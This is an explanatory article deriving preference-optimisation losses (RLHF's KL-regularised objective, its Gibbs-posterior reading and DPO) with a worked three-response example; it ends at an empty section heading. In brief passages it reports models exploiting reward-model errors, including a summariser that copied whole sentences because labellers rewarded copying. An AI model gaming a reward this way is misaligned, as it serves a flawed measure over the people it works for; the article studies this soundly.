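# Preference optimisation as probabilistic inference: how offline alignment losses are derived, regularised and unified

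## Background: preference data, reward and the reference model

Preference optimisation methods fine-tune a language model on judgements of which responses are better, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a numerical reward to the judgements and then train the model to produce responses that score highly. Offline methods use a stored set of judgements and never sample from the model during training. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023. Many preference optimisation losses can be derived as statistical inference. The original model and the preference signal together define an ideal probability distribution over responses, and training fits the model to that distribution.

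### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole response y as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A two-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 therefore has probability 0.1.

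In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each available action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and the policy is the model, written π(y|x), or π(y) when the prompt is fixed. Computing π(y) for a given response takes one pass through the model, but summing over all responses is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, there are about 10^51 sequences of just ten tokens. Much of the algebra in later sections is meant to avoid that sum.

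The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. It usually comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstration answers. It already writes fluently and follows instructions, and preference training is supposed to keep those abilities while changing which plausible answers the model is more likely to give.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

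A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, a winner y_w and a loser y_l, as judged by a person or another model.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI study that trained a version of GPT-2 on human judgements. The researchers collected comparisons instead of scores because they found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Raters picked the best of four responses, but even these choices were noisy. On sentiment and summarisation tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Any statistical model of such data has to allow for the same two responses being ranked in either order.

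The Bradley–Terry model does so with very little machinery. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(y), and that

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large gap makes the outcome nearly certain. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that every time raters compare responses, they perceive each response's reward plus some random error and pick the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve common in models of consumer choice), the logistic formula follows exactly.

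Developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the function r that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the dataset, which is logistic regression on differences in reward. If the dataset compares only two responses and one wins 731 times out of 1,000, the best-fitting difference in reward is the log-odds, log(731/269), which is about 1.

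The likelihood depends only on the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves that adding any constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the same preference probabilities as rewards of 100, 101 and 102. A fitted reward can therefore show that one response is better than another to the same prompt, but not that either is good. DPO depends on this invariance to constant shifts.

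The assumption of a single hidden reward is more troublesome because it requires preferences to be transitive, and pooled preferences need not be. Zeng and colleagues describe three raters, each perfectly consistent, who rank three answers 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. In their pooled votes, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each with probability 2/3. No assignment of rewards can reproduce that cycle. Zhao advises treating the model as a local approximation that happens to give a tractable loss, which seems about right.

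### A running example

All the derivations use the same small example, a single prompt with three possible responses. The regularisation strength β, introduced below, equals 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Response | π_ref | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference policy thus favours the worst response and rarely produces the best. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, C beats B with the same probability, and C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The first two probabilities determine the third because the log-odds add.

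### Kullback–Leibler divergence in two directions

The derivations need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is the average log-ratio of p to q over responses drawn from p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric.

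Take a policy π = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which has moved most of A's probability to C. Measured from π, the divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.585.

Measured the other way it is

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.498.

The two values are close here, but one can be finite while the other is infinite. For a policy that always answers C, KL(π‖π_ref) is log 10, about 2.303, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because the reference policy sometimes produces A or B and the new policy never does.

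When π is the policy in training and q is another distribution, KL(π‖q) is the reverse KL and KL(q‖π) is the forward KL. (Usage varies, and Zeng and colleagues at one point call KL(π‖π_ref) "forward", though it is more commonly called reverse.) Estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the policy itself, which no longer match the policy once it changes. Estimating the forward KL requires samples from q, which can come from a stored dataset. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) splits the forward KL from the data distribution to the model into the average negative log-probability of the text and a constant that does not depend on the model. Ordinary language-model training, which maximises the likelihood of the text, is therefore equivalent to minimising this forward KL.

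### The RLHF objective

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π, and the whole expression is then averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets the rate of exchange. In the words of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), it determines "how much reward is needed to justify departing" from the original model by a given distance.

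Three policies in the running example show the effect.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 | J at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), unchanged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.3 | 0.585 | 1.24 | 0.72 | −4.55 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.303 | 1.77 | −0.30 | −21.03 |

Of the three policies, the one that always answers C is best at β = 0.1, the intermediate policy is best at β = 1, and the unchanged reference model is best at β = 10. Among all possible policies, the best is exactly the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of r/β. The next section derives this formula.

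The KL penalty can discourage a move towards higher reward, and one reason to accept this is that the rewards may be wrong. The toy example assumes true rewards, but in practice they are estimated from a finite set of comparisons, and the estimates are least reliable for responses unlike any that the raters saw. A policy trained on the estimates alone may exploit their errors, which is the reason the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues, whose objective has the same form, give this reason and two others. The penalty preserves some randomness in the responses, and it helps with parts of the task that the reward does not cover. Their raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

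Divergences in practice are larger than those in the toy example. For 24-token continuations, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times more probable under the trained policy than under the original.

The penalty does little to correct errors in the judgements themselves. In the same study, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the posts. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers suspected that labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Offline methods learn from the same kind of judgement, so they have the same problem.

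### What offline training saves and what it gives up

The usual way to maximise J is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. According to Wang and colleagues, PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. It also generates new responses at every step. DPO needs no reward model or value model, and it doesn't generate responses during training.

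Collecting new human judgements during training is a separate difficulty. Ziegler and colleagues ran a live system in which sampling, labelling and retraining happened at the same time. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, experiments were hard to debug, and they often discovered bad labels only after a run had finished. They recommended collecting judgements in batches instead.

A fixed dataset provides no information about what it leaves out. Suppose someone builds a dataset for the running example by drawing 1,000 pairs from π_ref. About 460 pairs contain the same response twice, 360 compare A with B, 120 compare A with C, and only 60 compare B with C. The comparison of B with C is the rarest, though it matters most for an improved policy. A policy that had already shifted towards C would generate it far more often.

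How much this hurts performance depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared reward models trained only on judgements of the original model's text with reward models retrained throughout on judgements of the current policy's text. The policy kept generating samples in both cases, so the experiment isolates the effect of the judgements' age. For the style tasks, raters were evenly split between the resulting policies. For summarisation, they preferred the policy trained with fresh judgements on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though this could be noise because repeating the runs with human labellers was too expensive.

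Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain the gap theoretically in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Let C be a coverage factor, which is large when the starting model's responses carry little information about the desired policy. They prove that any learner restricted to comparisons of the starting model's responses needs, in the worst case, on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce its error to ε. A version of DPO that draws new pairs from the updated model in each round needs on the order of C log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are 10,000 C and about 4.6 C comparisons. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simplified class of policies, large enough batches and an annotator who labels every new batch on demand, so the ratio does not predict the difference for a real model. The mechanism, in which each round makes the next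 round's comparisons more informative, is still convincing.

The responses in an offline dataset can be sampled once from the model about to be trained, or they can come from other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains responses from a mixture of models, with preference labels from GPT-4. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 of its prompts and compared the stored responses with new ones from the models to be trained. Those models assigned higher probability to their own responses in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. Stored pairs like these mostly contain text that the model would seldom produce.

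Whether the responses come from the model being trained can matter a good deal. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses and improved it in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, the gain never exceeded 1.7 points and was often zero. The study attributes this to the origin of the responses, not their quality. aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on the same kind of responses, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that they came from a weaker model.

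*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that sampling from the current model can reveal ranking errors that a fixed dataset hides, but is limited to answers the model produces. A model that almost never writes the best answer will almost never receive a judgement on it, whereas a stored dataset may contain that answer because someone else wrote it.

### Where the methods differ

The methods in the following sections share this set-up but differ in three choices. The first is the target distribution, which the policy is trained to approach. In RLHF, the reward, β and the reverse KL penalty to the reference policy determine the target, so a different penalty gives a different target for the same rewards. The second is how to measure the distance between the trained policy and the target. Minimising forward or reverse KL gives the same policy if the model can match the target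 exactly, but different policies if it can only approximate it. The third is whether the loss averages over stored pairs, responses from the reference policy or responses from the policy in training. If the stored pairs in the running example compared only A with B, a loss averaged over them would contain no term for C.

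## The regularised optimum as a posterior distribution

For a fixed prompt, the RLHF objective J(π) has exactly one maximiser, the target policy π*. The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes's rule, so much of the literature treats preference training as statistical inference.

### Deriving the target policy

Written as sums over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

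where the probabilities π(y) must add up to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, and Zhao both handle that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ. They add a term λ(1 − Σ π(y)) to the objective (Zhao with the opposite sign) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) − λ = 0.

Rearranging gives

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β.

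The last term is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides therefore gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, and the probabilities add up to one only if that constant is 1/Z:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

In the running example at β = 1, response A keeps its weight of 0.6, B's weight becomes 0.3 × e = 0.815, and C's becomes 0.1 × e² = 0.739. The weights add up to Z = 2.154, and dividing each by Z gives the target policy.

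| β | Z | π* (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL(π*‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.277 | (0.072, 0.268, 0.660) | 1.587 | 1.061 |
| 1 | 2.154 | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 1.064 | 0.297 |
| 2 | 1.366 | (0.439, 0.362, 0.199) | 0.760 | 0.068 |

At β = 1 the best response, C, is still less probable than B, because B started out three times as probable and C's extra unit of reward multiplies its odds against B by only e, about 2.7. At β = 0.5 the factor is e², about 7.4, so C becomes more probable than B. As β tends to zero, all the probability moves to C, and as β grows, the target approaches the reference policy.

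Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights and Z by the same factor, so π* does not change. Comparisons determine rewards only up to such a constant, which is enough to determine π*.

### The objective as a distance from the target

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference policy cancels:

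J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The identity holds for every policy with finite KL(π‖π_ref). In *GIST*, a paper on selecting training data, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write it as a gap, J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*). Since a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions coincide, π* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value of J is β log Z.

| Policy (A, B, C) at β = 1 | J(π) | KL(π‖π*) | Sum |
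|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the reference | 0.5000 | 0.2675 | 0.7675 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.7150 | 0.0525 | 0.7675 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.3026 | 1.0701 | 0.7675 |
| π* | 0.7675 | 0 | 0.7675 |

The objective thus rises from 0.500 at the reference policy to 0.768 at the target. KL(π‖π*) measures the policy's divergence from the target, while the penalty KL(π‖π_ref) in the original objective measures its divergence from the reference policy.

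### Prior, likelihood and lower bound

Bayes's rule multiplies a prior, the probability of each possibility before seeing the data, by a likelihood, the probability of the data under that possibility. Dividing by the sum of these products over all possibilities gives the posterior. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley applied the rule to RLHF in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, Z is the sum, which statisticians call the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

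A likelihood must refer to an event, so Korbak and colleagues introduce a binary variable O, where O = 1 stands for optimality, and set P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)), taking β = 1. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without changing π*. In the running example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1.

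The posterior is the distribution of the responses that rejection sampling keeps. Suppose someone draws 1,000 responses from the reference policy and keeps each one with probability P(O = 1 | y). They keep about 81 of the 600 As, about 110 of the 300 Bs and all 100 Cs. The kept responses are 28% A, 38% B and 34% C, which is the target policy. This procedure needs no training, but it quickly becomes impractical as π* moves away from the reference policy. At 10 nats, the distance that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment models, it keeps at most one draw in 22,000.

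Variational inference avoids this waste by searching a convenient family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family contains whatever distributions the neural network can represent. The search maximises a lower bound on the log of the evidence:

log P(O = 1) = log Σ π_ref(y) P(O = 1 | y)

= log Σ π(y) [π_ref(y) P(O = 1 | y) / π(y)]

≥ Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) P(O = 1 | y) / π(y)]

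= E[r(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The second line multiplies and divides by π(y). The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The last line, called the evidence lower bound, is the RLHF objective at β = 1. For other values of β, replacing r with r/β gives J(π)/β.

The bound is below the log-evidence by exactly KL(π‖π*). With the shifted rewards, the log-evidence in the example is log 0.292 = −1.232, and the bound at the reference policy is −1.5. The difference is 0.268, the KL divergence computed earlier.

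### What happens without the penalty

If β is zero, only expected reward matters, so the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, which is C in the example. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse". They distinguish it from poor exploration and errors in the reward, since an optimiser that tried every response and had a perfect reward function would still collapse. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation that found decreased fluency and diversity.

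Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that users might want only a single best answer for translation or summarisation. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The second reply does not fully address the objection, because the collapsed policy gives the output with the highest reward, which need not be the most probable one under the original model.

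They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it minimises divergence, not because it maximises reward. Training on reward without the KL term degrades the text. Generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence from a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to RLHF. This is good evidence that the target distribution matters more than the choice of algorithm. The reward is still needed in RLHF because it helps to define the target.

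Stopping training early can also protect against collapse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. At a given divergence, the penalties yield more measured reward but no more of the true reward that the measure stands in for. A policy stopped early has not reached π*, so the posterior describes the optimum that training is moving towards and may describe the released model poorly.

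Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) during RLHF. The formula for π* implies such a relation when the target is near the reference policy. Let V be the variance of the reward under π_ref. When β is large, the gain in expected reward is about V/β and the divergence is about V/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2V × KL). In the running example, V is 0.45, and at β = 2 the approximation √(2V × KL) gives a gain of 0.247, compared with a true gain of 0.260. But this relation compares the optima for different values of β, whereas the observed one compares successive stages of a single training run.

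### Control as inference

The optimality variable is older than RLHF for language models. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews work that treats choosing actions as inference. A variable O_t indicates whether the agent's action at step t was optimal, and the probability that it was, given the state and action, is exp(r). Conditioning on optimality at every step gives a posterior over trajectories in which high-reward trajectories are exponentially more probable.

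Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, so the lower bound contains an entropy bonus, where entropy measures how random the policy is. If the prior is instead the language model π_ref, the entropy bonus becomes a KL penalty to π_ref.

In a random environment, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's events as well as those of the actions, so the general theory can produce a policy that takes extreme risks as if it could control its luck. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed. Ordinary text generation does not have this problem, because once a token is chosen, appending it to the text is deterministic. The problem would return if y were a whole conversation, since reweighting complete conversations by reward would also reweight the user's replies.

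A posterior over complete responses also determines the probability of each next token. Huang and colleagues give the formula

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) Z(sa)/Z(s),

where s is the prompt and the text so far, sa is the same text with token a added, and Z(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations of s. Suppose B and C begin with the same token and A begins with another. The shared token has probability 0.4 under the reference policy, and the average of exp(r) over its continuations is 3.886. Its probability under the target is therefore 0.4 × 3.886/2.154, or about 0.72. For a real language model the average covers every possible continuation, which is why nobody can obtain π* by simply adjusting token probabilities as the text is generated.

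### The Gibbs posterior

Recent papers often call π* a Gibbs distribution. The term comes from statistical physics, where a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on reconciling the stages of post-training, accordingly calls the reciprocal of the KL coefficient an inverse temperature.

The corresponding object in statistics is the Gibbs posterior, which replaces the negative log-likelihood in Bayes's rule with a chosen loss function multiplied by a learning rate. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes it as the distribution that optimally trades off expected loss against KL divergence from the prior. With −r as the loss and 1/β as the learning rate, this trade-off becomes the RLHF objective.

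"Gibbs posterior" is the more accurate name for π*, because it does not imply that the likelihood comes from a probability model. Fan uses this name and calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". Fan also describes PPO as approximately minimising the forward KL to this posterior, but in the identity above, maximising J minimises the reverse KL.

Huang and colleagues use the Gibbs posterior to decide which data to train on. An automatic checker gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. At β = 0.1, an incorrect response receives e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, of the weight of a correct one that is equally probable under the reference policy. The target is then almost exactly the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer, so the Bayesian reading can be taken almost literally here.

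They calculated that the reference policy differs most from this target in the improbable tokens of correct responses and the probable tokens of incorrect ones. Selecting responses and tokens on this basis improved accuracy in 29 of 30 settings across three small models. The method uses rough substitutes for the theoretical quantities, such as whether a token's probability is above the average for its response. The analysis also does not determine how many responses of each kind to keep. The experiments therefore support the selection rule more directly than the theory behind it.

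### A posterior over responses

A Bayesian posterior usually expresses uncertainty about something unknown, but π*(C) = 0.343 means that the target policy answers C 34% of the time. It is not the probability that C is the best response, because the example stipulates that C is best.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the distribution obtained by exponentiating average rewards can differ greatly from the true posterior over which action is best. In its test problem, one action gives a reward of 1, a second gives either +2 or −2 with equal prior probability, and all the others give slightly less than 1. The second action has a 50% chance of being the best, and a single trial would reveal whether it is. But its average reward is zero, so exponentiating gives it very little probability. With 100 actions, a reward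 of 0.9 for the ordinary ones and a temperature of 1, its "posterior" probability is 0.4%, so a learner following that policy would rarely try it.

Offline preference training does not explore, so it avoids this particular failure, but it still does not represent uncertainty about the rewards. If B beats A in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the estimated difference in reward is about 1, with a standard error of 0.07. If B wins 19 of 26, the estimate is again about 1, but the standard error is 0.44. Both datasets lead to practically the same π*. A Bayesian treatment of the rewards or a posterior over the model's weights would distinguish them, but the RLHF objective contains neither.

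### A likelihood by choice

Raters supply comparisons, and developers fit r to them with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Nobody observes O = 1, and the factor exp(r/β) is then assumed. Levine grants that it may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary" but justifies it by the natural posterior it produces.

A different rule for setting P(O = 1 | y) would give a different posterior, even if it ranked A, B and C in the same order. For example, if P(O = 1 | y) were 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1 for C, Bayes's rule would give the posterior (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). In the running example, no value of β makes this posterior the policy that optimises J.

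One argument for the exponential is that updating on one reward and then on another gives the same policy as updating once on their sum. Statisticians have used coherence requirements of this kind to defend it more generally. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) credits Bissiri and colleagues with showing that, under a restrictive definition of coherent belief updates, exponentiating a loss is a valid way to update on it. This result supports the form of the update for a given loss, but it does not justify the choice of loss.

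In some applications the likelihood is the actual probability of an event. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A reward fitted to general judgements of quality is not the log-probability of any such event.

Any policy p that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref is a posterior in this sense, because setting r(y) = β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)) makes p the target policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this construction to make a chosen mixture of Gaussian distributions the target of reinforcement learning. In the running example, rewards of −0.588, 0.105 and 1.204 would make the uniform policy optimal at β = 1. The fact that π* is a posterior is therefore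 no evidence that it is a good policy, since its quality depends on the reward and the reference model.

### No natural value for β

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability model fixes the scale of the log-likelihood, so the natural temperature is one. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) contrasts this with updating on a loss, where the learning rate is part of the specification of preferences and must be calibrated. It interprets a posterior as belief only when the loss is a log-likelihood, and calls the others "decision posteriors". RLHF with a fitted reward seems to produce a decision posterior.

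The Bradley–Terry model fixes the units of reward, since a difference of 1 means that the response with the higher reward is preferred with probability 73.1%. β is therefore more than a choice of units, even though doubling both β and all the rewards leaves π* unchanged.

In those units, when β = 1, the target policy's odds of C against A are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference policy's odds. Raters prefer C to A with odds of 7.39 to 1, and the reference policy produces C and A with odds of 1 to 6, so the target policy's odds are 1.23 to 1. At β = 0.5 the raters' odds are squared before multiplying, as though two independent raters had each contributed the same evidence. At β = 2 their square root is used instead. Probability theory does not determine how many raters' worth of evidence the reward should count for.

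Statisticians have devised rules for choosing the learning rate, but the rules give different results. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) tested two of them on a problem where intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. One rule achieved this at every sample size. The other, SafeBayes, tended to choose too large a learning rate, so its intervals contained the true value too rarely. These rules do not transfer directly to language models, because a policy has no true value for an interval to contain. Zhao calls the best β "empirical", since it can change with the quality of the preference data, the strength of the reference model and how much the behaviour is meant to change.

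### What the view adds

Deriving π* requires only calculus, and calling the policy a posterior does not change it. The interpretation is useful in practice because it lets developers define the target separately from the method of reaching it, which Korbak and colleagues consider the main advantage of their approach.

The target need not come from a numerical reward. To forbid response A, a developer can multiply π_ref by zero for A and by one for B and C, then normalise. The result is (0, 0.75, 0.25), in which B and C keep their original odds of three to one. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every A produces this policy exactly, and training can approximate it. Developers can also fit the policy with other divergences or use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating a target and fitting the policy to it.

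Separating the target from its approximation also helps to diagnose failures. When Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation model learned to copy whole sentences, the fault probably lay in the target, because the labellers' judgements rewarded copying, so a better optimiser would not have helped. If a model instead fails to produce responses that have high probability under π*, the approximation is at fault.

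Finally, the formula can be used in reverse to recover rewards from π* and π_ref. At β = 1, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −0.768, 0.232 and 1.232, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z = 0.768. A policy and its reference model therefore determine the rewards for which that policy would be optimal, up to a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

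## Direct preference optimisation as maximum likelihood

RLHF fits a reward to the comparisons and then searches for the policy that is optimal for that reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged the two steps. Every policy implies rewards for which it would be optimal, so DPO adjusts the policy until the rewards it implies fit the comparisons. The policy is then already optimal for the fitted rewards, and no reinforcement learning step is needed.

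### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for π*, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

The infeasible sum over all responses cancels, leaving only four log-probabilities, those of two responses under two models. In the running example at β = 1, the log-ratios of C and B under π* differ by 1, so raters prefer C to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731.

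Nobody has π* at the start, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and looks for the π that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. Write ρ for the margin, the winner's log-ratio log(π/π_ref) minus the loser's. The loss is then

L(π) = −E[log σ(βρ)],

averaged over the preference pairs. This is the same logistic regression that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, except that the implicit reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) replaces the separate model.

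Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent all Bradley–Terry preferences. Subtracting β log Z from any reward function gives an implicit reward with the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. The β log Z term also cancels for rankings of more than two responses.

### The gradient

Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's weights gives

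∇L = −β E[σ(−βρ) (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))].

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. The factor σ(−βρ) is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the opposite outcome. It is 0.5 at the start, when π equals π_ref, and it shrinks as the model learns to predict the label. The reference policy affects the gradient only through this factor. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper swaps winner and loser in this derivation. The version in the main text is correct.)

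Suppose raters compare C with A 1,000 times, and C wins 881 times, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. At the reference policy every label has weight 0.5, so the 881 labels for C outweigh the 119 for A. At π* the margin is 2. Each label for C now has weight 0.119 and each label for A has weight 0.881, so the two groups total about 105 each and cancel. The minority labels stop the margin from growing further. If raters had always chosen C, nothing in the loss would stop it, a problem discussed in the next section.

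### Two separate inferences

DPO combines two inferences that are easy to confuse. The first estimates rewards from raters' recorded comparisons by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood. It uses no prior and produces a single best-fitting set of rewards, with no measure of uncertainty. The second forms the posterior over responses, with π_ref as the prior. DPO writes the rewards in terms of the posterior they define, so it needs optimisation only for the first inference and gets the second by algebra.

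The reference policy is therefore a prior over responses and not over rewards. It does not make DPO more cautious when comparisons are few.

The comparisons also contain no information about β. If B beats A in 73.1% of comparisons, the best fit has βρ = 1 for any β. At β = 1, the margin ρ is 1 and the odds of B against A rise from 0.5 to 1.36. At β = 0.5, the margin is 2 and the odds rise to 3.69. If the model can represent both policies, they reach the same loss of 0.582, so developers cannot choose between these values of β by comparing the lowest losses.

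### What the equivalence requires

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. More exactly, the two have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy class can express π*, the data cover the responses, and training reaches the global minimum.

**Bradley–Terry preferences.** In the earlier cycle, each of three answers beats the next with probability 2/3. If the dataset compares only answer 1 with answer 2 and answer 2 with answer 3, the fitted rewards fall by log 2 at each step. This implies that answer 1 beats answer 3 with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 1/3. A flexible reward model trained on the same data makes the same mistake. When the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, both methods therefore depart from the raters' preferences but may still agree with each other.

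Random labelling errors also break the Bradley–Terry model. If coin flips replace a tenth of the labels in the running example, the log-odds of B against A fall from 1 to 0.89 and those of C against A from 2 to 1.68, so the log-odds no longer add. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that RLHF with a rich enough class of reward models absorbs most of this kind of error and that DPO does not. The argument assumes that the class contains a nearly correct reward function, but maximum likelihood on the contaminated labels need not select it. The claim is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

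**Coverage.** If no pair contains C, the loss does not determine C's probability. A later section deals with unseen responses.

In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, whereas PPO includes the penalty throughout training. If DPO training stops early, the policy has fitted only part of the reward differences. In the running example with β = 1, stopping when every margin had reached half its final value would give the policy (0.439, 0.362, 0.199), which is the target for β = 2. In practice, margins grow at different rates, so an early-stopped policy need not match the target for any β.

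PPO can miss the optimum too. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive continuations of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. No policy can obtain more reward than the target policy at the same divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of its own optimum. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time. These experiments are good evidence that DPO is a practical optimiser, at least for models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they do not test whether the two methods share an optimum.

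### When the policy cannot express the optimum

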